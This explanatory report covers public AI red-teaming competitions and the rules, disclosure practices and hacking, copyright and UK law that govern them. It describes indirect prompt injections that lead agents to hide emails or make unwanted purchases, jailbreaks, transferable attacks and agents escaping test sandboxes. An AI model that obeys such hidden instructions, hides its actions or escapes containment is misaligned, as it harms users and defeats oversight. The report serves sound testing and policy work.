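# Rules, Disclosure and Liability in Public AI Attack Competitions

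## What an AI attack competition is and who is involved

An AI attack competition is an event that rewards outsiders for making an AI system, or the software built around it, fail in ways that written rules define. The host is the organisation that writes and enforces the rules and runs the platform or venue, and the contestants are the people who enter. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a blog post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), argues that such events are useful because real attackers adapt their methods to each new defence, so a fixed list of test attacks soon becomes outdated.

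*LLMs adversarial testing with HackerOne* (Bozdemir and Bertollo) traces the field's growth to a public event at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023. In October 2026 the security company Gray Swan opened its largest competition yet. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) put the prize money at $300,000 and listed Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI as sponsors.

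Outsiders also test AI systems in other ways, under other kinds of permission. In a bug bounty, the owner of a system offers a standing reward to anyone who reports a qualifying defect. *BountyBench* (2025), a benchmark made from 40 such awards, describes the usual process. The finder writes up the defect with steps to reproduce it, the owner's experts correspond with the finder for weeks or months while they check it, and the owner pays if they confirm the defect. A competition, by contrast, has a closing date and usually a ranking, and its host may not own any of the targets.

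An invited red team is a group of testers whom a developer, or a firm working for it, selects and binds by contract. Gray Swan runs private arenas of this kind alongside its public one. Kahn reports that testers in the private arenas sign nondisclosure agreements and sometimes attack models without their guardrails, while the public arena offers only models with guardrails. Microsoft has its own External Red Team Alliance, which Siva Kumar (2026) describes in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* as a partnership with universities, researchers and regional experts. Independent researchers test without an invitation, so they have only the permission that a product's ordinary terms give them.

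People in the field use these labels loosely, so an event's written terms matter more to a contestant than its name. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection AI, calls Gray Swan's $300,000 event a "public bug bounty", although it ran for only three weeks.

### Four formats

In a prompt arena, contestants write text to make a model misbehave, and the platform gives them quick feedback. Early arenas mostly rewarded jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model produce something its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a homework tutor trained to give only hints might write the whole essay when a pupil presents the request as a scene in a play. As companies moved from chatbots to agents (AI models that act through tools such as a browser or an email account), hosts added indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in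 material the agent reads.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of indirect prompt injection in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. A fake marketing message contains instructions to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The assistant complies, and the user sees nothing wrong with the summary and misses the deadline. In the competition the paper studied, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. Contestants could see the agent's whole conversation beforehand, which a real attacker rarely can, so Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

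A software exploit contest, such as Pwn2Own, pays for software vulnerabilities, which are defects in code that let an attacker cross a security boundary. For example, a mild vulnerability in a coding assistant might let a downloaded project change the user's settings without first asking permission. It would be a zero-day if the vendor did not know of it or had not yet fixed it. Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, counted 24 unique zero-days on the opening day. The same host excludes most of the attacks seen in prompt arenas. Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026*, lists jailbreaks that cross no security boundary among the entries it will not accept.

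Flaw-reporting events reward a documented argument that a model does not behave as its developer describes. The main example is Generative Red Team 2, which the AI Village, a volunteer group, hosted at DEF CON in August 2024. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants filed 200 reports and earned $7,400 in total. They tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, against its model card, a document that describes a model's intended uses and limitations.

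The winner of the prize for best single submission wrote about the experience for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. When asked to summarise Nevada's "AI Sanitation Bill", the model OLMo produced a fluent summary of a law that does not exist. This is a model flaw, which means an unwanted behaviour of a model, whether or not it breaches security. There was no breach in this case, but a lawyer who relied on the summary could get into trouble.

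In the fourth format, automated systems compete without human operators. In the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, teams built programs that search open-source software for vulnerabilities and repair them. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), seven of 42 entrants reached the final, where their systems ran unattended for about 143 hours on 53 software projects. The organisers based scores on how much of a maintainer's time each result would save, so a working patch earned up to six points and proof of a vulnerability earned up to two.

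The organisers wrote most of the vulnerabilities themselves so that they would not be in any model's training data. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), an account of the winning entry, they also cut the systems off from the internet, except for approved AI services and the resources needed to build the systems. They did this for fairness, but it also kept the seven autonomous bug-finding systems away from other people's computers.

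Automation has since spread to contests between people. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) reports that every team at the event used language models somewhere in its work.

### Why a model flaw may have no owner and no patch

A software vulnerability is usually in code that a company or project maintains. The maintainer can find and change the faulty lines, then ship an update. The attack then normally fails on every machine that has installed the update. Model flaws differ on each of these points.

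The first difficulty is deciding whether a flaw exists, because a model's answers vary and developers describe its behavior in percentages. According to OLMo's model card, the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups, so one bad reply is consistent with the claim. McGregor and colleagues therefore rejected many reports that showed a single failure and asked contestants for evidence of systematic failure. The CSET writer had to expand a set of eight prompts to twenty before the judges would consider the larger award.

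It can also be unclear who is responsible for a flaw. OLMo ran at the event with a separate filter, WildGuard. When WildGuard flagged a request, the organisers' system added an instruction telling OLMo to refuse. They could have inserted a fixed refusal instead, and their choice let more jailbreaks through. The fault lay partly in the model, partly in the filter and partly in the way they were connected. Responsibility was easy to settle because one institute had made both OLMo and WildGuard. It could be harder to settle for a commercial product, which may combine parts from several companies.

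An attack built for one model can also work on others, which is called transfer. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that carried over to 21 of their 41 scenarios and to several families of models. CAISI found that attacks which beat the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. A contestant with such an attack has found a weakness that models from several competing companies share, and each company can fix it only in its own models.

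A flaw that is found may not get fixed. After the legal-advice finding, the OLMo team added a warning to the model card against relying on the model for professional advice. This helped people who read the card carefully, but it didn't change the model. Retraining is the obvious alternative, but it can backfire. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported on research in which training on more injection attacks made agents easier to hijack.

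The contrast has limits, because a company can take powers away from a tool even when it cannot predict what the model using it will do. Trend Micro, for example, traced exploitable weaknesses in three coding agents to overpowered developer tools and to misplaced trust between agents and users. The terms also vary, and *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "flaw" as the broadest one, including software vulnerabilities.

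### What each party wants

A host wants many good attacks, and often has a business that depends on them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how models perform on safety tests, uses attacks from the company's 19 public competitions. Gray Swan's *Latest News* reports a $40 million funding round and names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its security platform. The company therefore runs contests against models made by its own customers, so it matters who judges the attacks. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* describes a 2025 event for which the company had experts from the British and American government AI institutes calibrate its automated judges and hear appeals.

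Sponsors fund the prizes or supply the models. Some are governments, which want data. CAISI, for example, receives the attack strategies from the competition it helped to analyse and uses them to improve its own measurements. Other sponsors are developers, the companies or groups that make the models or products under attack. Reflection AI says it sponsors to support "the safety ecosystem" and to improve future models and safeguards. Developers also seem to want results they can cite in their safety reports and regulatory submissions, judging by Gray Swan's sales page, *Test Safety at Scale*, which promises them.

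Contestants enter for money, reputation and work. By June 2025, Gray Swan (2025) had paid out more than $370,000 and hired over ten participants as contractors. Payouts are uneven. At Generative Red Team 2, one security engineer earned $2,350, nearly a third of the total payout.

Bystanders have not entered the competition or agreed to its rules. They include people whose websites an agent visits, volunteers who maintain software found to be defective, and developers outside the contest whose models have the same weakness. They want to avoid harm and to be told about problems that affect them. Hosts can remove much of the risk to them by building imitations of real systems. Dziemian and colleagues used copies of real code repositories and mock web pages, and CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos* (2026) had players attack the AI agents of a fictional criminal organisation.

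### One entry from registration to publication

Suppose that a contestant enters a prompt arena in which the target is a shopping agent working in a mock online store.

An entrant registers and accepts the terms, which may exclude people by age or country, as CrowdStrike's do. The host may reserve the right to change the rules before the event opens, as Gray Swan did for a small contest at DEF CON. The host can give the entrant permission to attack its own platform and the systems of developers who have agreed to take part, but it cannot consent for anyone else.

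She then hides an instruction in a product review, and the agent adds garden gnomes to the basket. While watching it work, she notices that its browser tool will also open a file unrelated to the store. Whether she may look further depends on the competition's scope, which is the written list of targets, attack types and effects that the rules permit. In one of its challenges, Gray Swan limits contestants to designated targets and asks them to report serious weaknesses in Gray Swan's own systems responsibly.

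She may also want a safe harbor, which is a law, policy or promise that protects good-faith researchers from specified penalties. Gray Swan's *Security* includes a promise not to take legal action against people who report vulnerabilities in the company's products in good faith and under its policy. Such a promise binds only the company that makes it and does not settle who pays for losses. If the agent had somehow reached a real shop and ordered the gnomes, the shopkeeper would want to know who was liable, meaning who had to pay, even if the contestant had followed every rule.

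Judges then decide whether each attack succeeded. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, a program checked whether the AI agent had carried out the harmful action, and in most scenarios a second judge scored whether the agent's final reply hid it. Human panels have more discretion. During the first day of Generative Red Team 2, the panel added a $50 award for single-prompt findings, and by evening it had excluded jailbreaks from the award because people could mass-produce them. Such discretion raises the questions of who sets the standard of proof and whether a contestant can appeal.

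If the entry succeeds, the host can report the gnome attack to the agent's developer. The browser defect belongs to another company, which may never have heard of the contest. The usual practice for such a defect is coordinated disclosure, in which the contestant or host tells the browser's maker privately and publishes only after a fix or an agreed deadline. Pwn2Own's deadline is 90 days (securitypointbreak, 2026). The gnome attack may also affect other developers' agents. Longpre and colleagues found that companies do not by default share the reports they receive, so the finder must notify each one. If the contestant tests the review on a rival developer's live shopping agent to see whether the attack transfers, she is acting as an independent researcher, and the host's permission no longer protects her.

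The browser's maker patches its code, while the agent's developer might retrain the model, filter reviews or require the user to confirm each purchase. Whichever the developer chooses, someone has to decide how much improvement counts as a fix.

Last, the contestant wants to publish. Gray Swan's rules for the 2025 challenge imposed an embargo that kept attacks private until 30 days after the event. A month may be plenty of time to fix the browser bug but far too little for the gnome review, which could still work against agents that nobody has managed to fix. Dziemian and colleagues released 95 attacks that had succeeded against Qwen, an openly available model, and had failed to transfer to any closed model. They withheld most of the others from the public, but gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and gave the two government institutes the full set.

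## Which targets, attacks and tools the rules allow

The contestant who hid an instruction in a product review had permission to attack a shopping agent, but she couldn't tell from that alone whether she could explore its browser tool. A well-written scope would have made this clear. It lists the targets and exclusions, specifies where an attack may begin and what it must achieve, and designates someone to make the final decision on doubtful cases.

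### How a scope clause works

Trend Micro, which hosts the Pwn2Own contest, publishes the rules through the Zero Day Initiative, its programme for buying vulnerabilities from researchers. As of March 2026, the rules for that May's contest in Berlin listed 31 products in ten categories, from web browsers to databases built for AI. The host gives contestants the exact version and configuration of each target during registration, because a defect in an older release may already have a fix. It normally runs the targets on fully patched operating systems.

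The entry point, where an attack must begin, largely determines how hard the attack is, and the prizes reflect this. Taking control of a Windows 11 machine from an ordinary user account earns $30,000, while breaking into Windows's remote desktop service from a separate laptop on the contest network earns $200,000. In attacks on the email program Outlook, the victim may only open or view a message, because an attack that requires the victim to click through several warnings would prove little.

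Pwn2Own requires "arbitrary code execution", meaning that the attacker can make the target run instructions of the attacker's choosing. Contestants demonstrate this in person, in up to three attempts of ten minutes each. The exploit must also retrieve a piece of information, chosen by the host, that the application normally can't access. People in the room can see whether it succeeds, so the judges have fairly little to argue about.

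The rules exclude some attacks that would work but teach the vendor nothing. For one NVIDIA product, the Zero Day Initiative excludes attacks through pickle, a Python file format. Programmers have known for years that loading a pickle file can run code. The Zero Day Initiative also wants only new vulnerabilities, and it may pay less for an entry if it or the vendor can show prior knowledge of the vulnerability.

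Trend Micro alone decides what counts as a successful entry, its decisions are final, and it can change the rules or end the contest at any time without notice. These terms are risky for a contestant who has built an attack on a single product. Trend Micro reduces the risk a little by answering some questions beforehand, such as whether an attack that intercepts traffic between two machines would qualify for a prize. It can also accept an entry that breaks part of the rules and pay a reduced prize, which gives the contestant a reason to hand over the exploit.

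Other contests use much looser standards. At DEF CON 33, Gray Swan offered four $250 prizes for the attacks that most impressed its judges. That standard may be adequate when prizes total $1,000, but it gives contestants little basis for appealing a decision.

### The coding-agent category at Pwn2Own Berlin

A coding agent reads, writes and runs code on a programmer's computer, so an attacker who controls the agent may control the computer too. The Zero Day Initiative named three coding agents as targets, offering $40,000 each for Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and $30,000 for Cursor. The host installs them on Windows or macOS with their default settings. It leaves on the sandbox, a restricted space that keeps a program away from the rest of the machine, and does not use the modes that let an agent act without asking the user's permission.

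The attack must enter through something the contestant controls and the agent would encounter in ordinary work, such as a web page, a code repository or a media file. It must then run the contestant's chosen code and act outside the agent's intended sandbox and permissions. The user may interact with the agent several times during the attack, whereas the contest's general rule allows no help from the user beyond the action that starts it.

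Suppose a contestant puts hostile instructions in a repository file, and a user asks the agent to explain what the project does. If the agent reads the file and only starts giving rude answers, the contestant wins nothing, because the attack hasn't crossed a security boundary. If the agent asks to run a script and the user agrees, she probably still wins nothing, because the product has worked as intended. If the agent runs her program outside the sandbox without asking, her entry qualifies, provided that the vulnerability is new and no contestant drawn before her has beaten the same target.

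Several other exclusions concern how the user has set up the product. An attack does not count if it works only in an unsafe mode, or if it gets around the permission prompts using stored credentials or command shortcuts. It also does not count if it depends on another company's extension or MCP server (a connector that gives an agent access to outside tools and data), unless the product ships with it. These exclusions limit the contest to what the named developer controls and can fix. They also mean that a company learns little from the results about the risks of an employee running the same agent with the prompts off and a dozen extensions installed.

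The list leaves some cases unclear. The host excludes misleading displays "unrelated to permission prompts", so a trick that makes a dangerous permission request look harmless seems to remain eligible. Defects in an agent's "native tooling", the programs it uses to do its work, are also in scope. Trend Micro decides during registration which tools are native, and a contestant would want to know before doing much work on one.

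The jailbreak exclusion makes sense for a contest whose winners hand their exploits to the host for the vendor to fix, because a vendor's security team can't do much with an attack that only makes the model produce unwanted text. However, the exclusion depends on what the attack achieves, so it does not seem to bar hidden instructions as a method. An entry that begins with them might still qualify if they expose a vulnerability in the agent and lead to code running outside the sandbox.

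Trend Micro does pay for an assistant's misbehaviour in one other category, but only if the contestant has already taken control of a Microsoft 365 program such as Word. That break-in earns $150,000, and the contestant can earn $50,000 more through Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. One way is to make Copilot take at least two unauthorised actions, such as sending an email in the victim's name. Another is to make it leak the victim's data.

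### When misbehaviour is the target

Gray Swan ran the UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Contestants could win without finding any faulty code. The main sponsor was the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also contributed to the $171,800 prize fund.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a paper from Gray Swan and the institute, describes the 44 scenarios the organisers wrote. Each had an agent, a set of tools, rules for the agent to follow, and a harmful behaviour for the contestant to bring about. In one scenario, the agent is a medical clerk with the records of 100 patients, and the contestant has to make it reveal another person's record. In another, the agent sells insulin, which the law in the scenario caps at $35 a vial, and the contestant has to make it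 sell at least 1,250 vials at $350 or more. The tools were simulated, so the attacks did not harm real patients or customers.

Like Pwn2Own's, the scope defined the targets, the routes of attack and the required effect, but the details differed. The targets were 22 models from eight developers, including some unreleased ones. Contestants could attack through the chat itself or through material that the agent's tools returned, such as a log file containing a malicious line. The required effect was the behaviour described in the scenario, and Gray Swan also required the model itself to generate most of the harmful content. Without that condition, a contestant could paste in a finished scam letter, ask the model to repeat it, and claim a prize.

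Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attack attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded, or roughly one in 29. They broke every model repeatedly, across all the target behaviours. The success rates Gray Swan (2025) published for each model ranged from 1.47% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in "thinking" mode to 6.49% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Larger models were not reliably safer. Attackers succeeded slightly more often against OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (2.58%) than against GPT-4o (2.41%), although *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes GPT-4.5 as about ten times larger.

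The entry point made more difference. In the paper's averages, direct attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time and indirect ones 27.1%. The paper's average for all attacks, 12.7%, is about twice the highest rate Gray Swan published for any single model, apparently because the paper divides successes by user sessions, each of which may include many attempts. Neither set of figures measures the chance that an attack on a real product will work, because contestants chose which models to attack and kept revising their attempts, and an attacker outside a contest may need only one success.

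Gray Swan counted only one break per contestant for each combination of model and behaviour, because a contestant with a reusable attack could otherwise have kept scoring with it all month. The researchers found one template that worked on 58% of the behaviours on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash with only the harmful request swapped. Even with this limit, five people tied for first place with 924 breaks each, close to the maximum of 968 for 22 models and 44 behaviours, and speed decided their order. Gray Swan also set aside $10,000 for examples of agents refusing harmless requests, which was useful because a model that refused everything would otherwise have looked perfect.

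A panel of AI judges gave an immediate verdict on most entries, and contestants who disagreed could ask for a human review. The host had announced that experts from both the British and American institutes would do these reviews, but Gray Swan later reported that the British institute handled all the manual appeals. An entry that won on appeal kept its original submission time. This protected contestants racing for the $300 bounties, which went to the first person to break a given model on every behaviour in a weekly wave.

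The institute heard appeals, so the developers did not judge attacks on their own models. As the main sponsor, which also offered the ten best contestants fast-tracked job interviews, the institute had its own interests, but none in making a particular model look good. The automated judging may have been weaker. The researchers later filtered attacks with a stricter AI judge before choosing some for a permanent test set, which suggests that they did not consider every accepted break equally solid.

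The first of two rules on how contestants could work banned automation. Gray Swan was paying for human ingenuity, and it required contestants to write every submission by hand and enter it through the platform, citing fairness and authenticity. The average contestant made about 900 attempts under this rule, so the results describe what patient people can do, and an attacker with a program to generate variations might do better. The Zero Day Initiative, which hosts Pwn2Own, takes nearly the opposite approach for some kinds of attempt. The exploit must run from a single command, and the contestant may not touch it again until it has worked, because a vendor needs to know that an attack works without its inventor's help.

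The other rule forbade attempts to identify the models, which appeared under the names of stars and constellations, such as Polaris and Orion. Contestants who broke this rule risked disqualification. Anonymity makes it harder to favour or punish a particular company, and it suits developers who are testing an unreleased product. After the event Gray Swan named 15 of the models and kept seven anonymous at their developers' request, though the public could still see how those seven had performed. Contestants who did not know whose model they had broken could not warn its developer themselves, so they depended on the host to do it.

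### What no host can authorise

Because a host cannot consent for outsiders, its rules have to keep contestants away from strangers' websites and computers.

Pwn2Own protects third parties mainly by restricting where attacks may start. For example, the Zero Day Initiative requires browser attacks to come from a web server on the contestant's laptop inside the contest network, so contestants have no reason to put a hostile page on the public internet. The rules do not separately ban attacks on third parties' systems. Such a ban would be useful in the coding-agent category, because products such as Claude Code and Codex depend on models that run on the developers' servers. The listed target is the product on the contest machine, and contestants would be unwise to assume they may also probe those servers.

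Indirect prompt injection makes it even easier to involve strangers. Kahn describes how a real attacker might put hidden text on a scam website or post images to an online forum for agents to find. A contestant who practised this way could hijack the next visitor's agent, with no way of knowing whose it was or what it could do. Contestants in the 2025 challenge did not need a real website because they could place their instructions in the output of simulated tools.

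Contest hosts cannot exempt contestants from the law. Trend Micro warns contestants that export and import controls may apply to the software they bring to the contest, and makes them responsible for complying. It also excludes residents of countries under a US embargo.

The clearest legal limit is on content that is illegal to create. A simulation can make a dangerous action harmless, such as transferring a fictional bank's entire balance, but an image of child sexual abuse is illegal wherever the model was running. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on a new law, explains that creating, possessing or distributing such images is a crime in the UK even when AI made them. A host that kept a record of a successful attack of this kind could therefore possess illegal material, as could the judges who reviewed it.

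This law has also obstructed people who want to test safeguards. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against such material online, pointed out in *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) that testers risked committing an offence even if they produced an image inadvertently. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister in charge of the bill, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that companies were legally blocked from testing or faced significant legal risk, so developers could not tell when their safeguards had failed.

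The Crime and Policing Act offers a narrow way round this problem. It received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to the UK government's document collection *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Under the scheme Hanson set out, ministers can make regulations that give testers a defence to specified offences, but only testers authorised by the Secretary of State. The power applies across the UK and covers child sexual abuse material, extreme pornography, non-consensual intimate images and some kinds of text, such as advice on how to groom a child. The UK government's press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* gave AI developers and charities like the Internet Watch Foundation as examples of the testers ministers would designate.

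The Act therefore protects testers only if ministers have made the regulations, the tester is authorised, and the regulations specify the offence in question. Entering a public contest does not provide that authorisation, even when a government institute sponsors the prizes. The Act also makes it an offence to adapt, possess or supply a model optimised to produce such images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The UK government says the testing power lets relevant organisations hold these models for an appropriate purpose. It would not protect a contestant who adapted one at home to show how easily it could be done.

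An open contest probably could not handle this kind of testing safely. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) reported plans for an expert group to protect sensitive data, prevent leaks of illegal content and support testers who might find the work distressing. A host with hundreds of anonymous contestants working remotely can offer few of these protections. Even storing the material raises legal questions. A government memorandum published by the UK Parliament notes that an earlier version of the testing power expressly covered the retention of information in connection with tests. The sensible rule is to exclude such material completely and to tell contestants what to do if a model produces it anyway, starting with stopping and not sharing it.

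### Test environments and human supervision

Where a host can give permission, the test environment determines how much damage a successful attack can do. The AI Cyber Challenge cut its systems off from the internet. Pwn2Own's host runs many of its targets in virtual machines, which are simulated computers that it can discard afterwards. Prompt arenas use simulated services, which have to be realistic because a developer learns little about real shops from an agent that will attack only an obviously fake one.

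A realistic test environment can have its own vulnerabilities. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the company attacks its environments before using them and has outsiders do the same, to see whether anything can escape. It also monitors agents during tests for signs that one has found a zero-day and broken out. In the 2025 challenge, the tools were simulated and the main worry was that the agent would misuse them. Now a host has to consider that an agent may attack the test environment itself.

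The public Arena offers only models with guardrails, which gives some further protection. Guardrails should not be the main barrier, because contestants are trying to get past them and some will succeed. When that happens, the simulated tools and the closed network have to prevent harm. Because some models in Gray Swan's private arenas have no guardrails, the company vets the people who enter. Their nondisclosure agreements discourage people from leaking information but have no effect on an agent that finds a way out.

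Public contests can serve as part of the vetting. In the relaunched Arena, Gray Swan may invite top performers to join its private testing work after seeing how they behave when money is at stake. Pwn2Own checks people more formally. Contestants must be adults, open a researcher account, name any company they represent, prove their identity if the host asks, and attend in person. Gray Swan's rules for the 2025 challenge were much lighter, and their only identity requirement was that each person register once. That seems reasonable for an arena where the worst outcome is a simulated insulin sale, but less so where the agent has strong hacking abilities and runs on a real computer.

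The October 2026 relaunch added a rule about supervision. According to Kahn, a human participant must drive each AI agent under test, and the host bars participants from the current competition and future ones if it catches them ignoring an agent that does things it shouldn't. The rule covers only the agents under test, so it does not settle whether contestants may use a separate model to help write their attacks. That question has become more pressing since 2025, because every team at Pwn2Own Berlin used language models somewhere in its work.

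Such a rule made sense because AI agents left their test environments in 2026 and reached outside systems. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* linked these escapes to tests of hacking ability with the guardrails off. Because an agent can choose its own next step, the scope has to limit the agent's actions as well as what the contestant types, and somebody has to watch those actions. If an agent starts to probe an address outside the list of targets, the contestant should stop it and tell the host, even when her attack is about to succeed. Gray Swan's penalty fits this duty well because it punishes the contestant for ignoring the agent, even if no outsider has been harmed.

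The host has the larger share of the duty because it built the environment and knows every address that should be in it, while a contestant sees only one session and may not be able to tell a mock website from a real one. The host can block all other addresses in advance, monitor all the sessions together, and cut the connection. It must be able to cut the connection automatically, since an agent can take twenty steps while the contestant is still reading about the first. Pwn2Own already has a modest version of such a stop. After a failed attempt, the Zero Day Initiative requires the contestant to terminate every exploit program, and the host may switch off the target or disconnect it from the contest network while the contestant looks for the mistake.

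## What hacking and copyright law say about attacking an AI system

A contestant who breaks a contest's rules usually risks only disqualification, but if the attack also breaks the law, she may face prosecution or a lawsuit. The two most important federal statutes in the United States are the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, which is the main law against hacking, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works.

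The CFAA requires permission from whoever controls the computer, and section 1201 requires it from the copyright owner. For a commercial chatbot, these are usually the same company. A host that runs somebody else's model on its own machines can permit attacks on the machines, but it can't permit anyone to bypass an access control on the model.

### Why permission decides most hacking cases

The CFAA makes it an offence to obtain information from a "protected computer" by accessing it without authorisation or by exceeding the access one has been given. Courts read "protected computer" to include nearly any machine connected to the internet, according to a 2022 client alert from the law firm WSGR, so the servers behind a commercial AI model almost certainly qualify.

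Whether an attack is a hacking offence depends much more on permission than on technique. A contestant at Pwn2Own who takes control of a Windows laptop commits no hacking offence, because the host has invited her to try. If she ran the same program against a laptop in the hotel lobby, she would be breaking into a stranger's computer.

People who have some access and misuse it are harder to judge. American courts used to disagree about whether a person exceeded authorised access by breaking a rule about how to use a system, a reading that could have made it a federal crime to breach a website's terms of service. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a licence-plate database in return for money, although he was entitled to use it only for police work. The court held that he had not violated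 the CFAA, because the Act applies to people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not to people who enter permitted parts for a bad reason. The majority compared this test to asking whether a gate is up or down.

This was good news for people who test AI systems. A customer who types a jailbreak into a chatbot is sending text to a model, which is what her account is for. If the model gives a dangerous answer, she has not obviously entered a forbidden part of the computer. But if the chatbot is connected to a shop's records and her prompt makes it reveal another customer's address, she looks much more like someone who has, because her account was never meant to reach that record.

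The court left open whether only a technical barrier can put a computer system off limits, or whether a contract or policy can too. This matters to contestants because a developer may forbid adversarial testing in its terms but have no technical means of preventing it.

The CFAA's separate damage provision applies to anyone who knowingly transmits a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally causes damage without authorisation. This could be important for indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker may never log in to the victim's system. If an attacker hides an instruction intended to make someone else's agent delete that person's files, and the agent does so, prosecutors might rely on the damage provision and avoid the question of who accessed the computer. This is an inference from the statute's wording, and courts may read it differently.

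Victims can also sue under the Act, typically if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year. The cost of investigating an intrusion can count towards this sum, so a developer might reach it even if the attacker took nothing of value.

### The Justice Department's 2022 charging policy

Security researchers had reason to worry about prosecution. WSGR cites a case from 2000 in which the Justice Department charged a person who had found a vulnerability in an email system and reported it to the provider. The department dropped the charges only after the defendant appealed.

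In May 2022 the U.S. Department of Justice directed federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research. The department's announcement of the new policy defines such research by three requirements. The researcher must access the computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability in good faith. She must work in a way designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public. She must use what she learns primarily to promote the security or safety of that class of device or service, or of its users.

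The word "solely" is a problem for contestants, most of whom also want to win money. WSGR warned that prosecutors seemed free to pursue research they thought had mixed motives. The department's example of bad faith is looking for vulnerabilities in order to extort the owner, which is very different from entering a contest with an advertised prize. However, the announcement does not mention prizes or bounties. A contestant who attacks a service without the company's invitation in order to improve her ranking might have more trouble showing good faith than an academic who runs the same test.

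The condition on avoiding harm is easier to apply. A contestant who tries a hidden instruction on an email account she created for the purpose has taken care to protect other people, but one who posts it on a public forum to see whose agent picks it up has not. The condition on use would probably exclude someone who keeps a working attack to sell to criminals, while reporting the attack to the developer fits the definition well.

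Under the policy, ordinary breaches of terms of service are also not enough by themselves for a federal charge. The department gives the example of using a pseudonym on a social network that bans pseudonyms. It contrasts this with someone who is allowed to use one email account but knowingly reads other people's email.

WSGR identified two situations in which prosecutors may still bring charges over a breach of terms. In the first, a contract or policy entirely prohibits the person from accessing particular computers or files. In the second, the person continues after receiving and understanding an unambiguous written demand to stop. A contestant who receives such a demand from a developer should stop testing its service, even if the competition is still running.

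The policy binds federal prosecutors, who must consult the department's computer crime section before charging anyone under the CFAA. If that section advises against a charge, they must inform the Deputy Attorney General, and in some cases obtain approval, before going ahead. But the policy does not change the statute, and a later administration can withdraw it. State prosecutors can still bring charges under their own hacking laws, and companies can still sue. WSGR argued that the policy might increase the risk of civil suits by drawing attention to the department's view that research can technically violate the CFAA. That effect is probably small, since a company would still have to prove its case.

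For AI contests, the main gap is that the definition covers only security flaws and vulnerabilities. HackerOne's *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA to Protect Independent* (2024), a letter from a company that runs bug bounties, asked the department to extend the policy to tests for bias, discrimination, toxic content and misinformation. The contestant who caught OLMo summarising a law that does not exist, for example, found a flaw that was not obviously a security problem. The gap matters only when the tester's access is unauthorised. The OLMo contestant had the host's permission and so did not need the policy's protection.

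The department has apparently not revised the policy for AI. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which supports legal protection for researchers, wrote after a copyright ruling in October 2024 that the department was exploring CFAA protections for people who disclose AI flaws. But the department's archived announcement of the 2022 policy, last updated in February 2025, still defines good-faith research in terms of security.

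### Section 1201 and the Voting Village

Section 1201 prohibits circumventing a technological measure that "effectively" controls access to a copyrighted work, whether or not the person then copies anything. To "circumvent" a measure means to decrypt, bypass, remove, deactivate or otherwise get round it without the copyright owner's authority. A measure "effectively" controls access if, in normal operation, a user needs to apply information, or a process or treatment, with the owner's authority to gain access. A password system is the standard example. Criminal penalties apply to wilful violations for commercial advantage or private financial gain, which could be a problem for somebody competing for a cash prize.

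Every three years the Librarian of Congress can adopt temporary exemptions from the ban on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who directs the US Copyright Office. People who want an exemption must show that the ban is interfering with lawful uses of a class of works, or is likely to do so in the next three years.

The Voting Village, which opened at the DEF CON conference in July 2017, showed how such an exemption could support a public event. The organisers acquired used voting machines and let visitors take them apart and attack them. One visitor got into a machine over its wireless connection in about an hour and a half. Because the organisers had the machines, permission under the CFAA was fairly simple. Copyright was a separate problem, because a manufacturer may still hold the copyright in a machine's software, and keep that software locked, after selling the machine.

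In 2015 the Librarian had adopted an exemption for security research that dealt with this problem and explicitly covered voting machines. Researchers had to acquire the device lawfully, work in a controlled environment designed to avoid harm, and comply with other laws, including the CFAA. In 2018 the Librarian removed the word "controlled" and the limits on types of device, but still required either a lawfully acquired device or permission from the computer's owner or operator.

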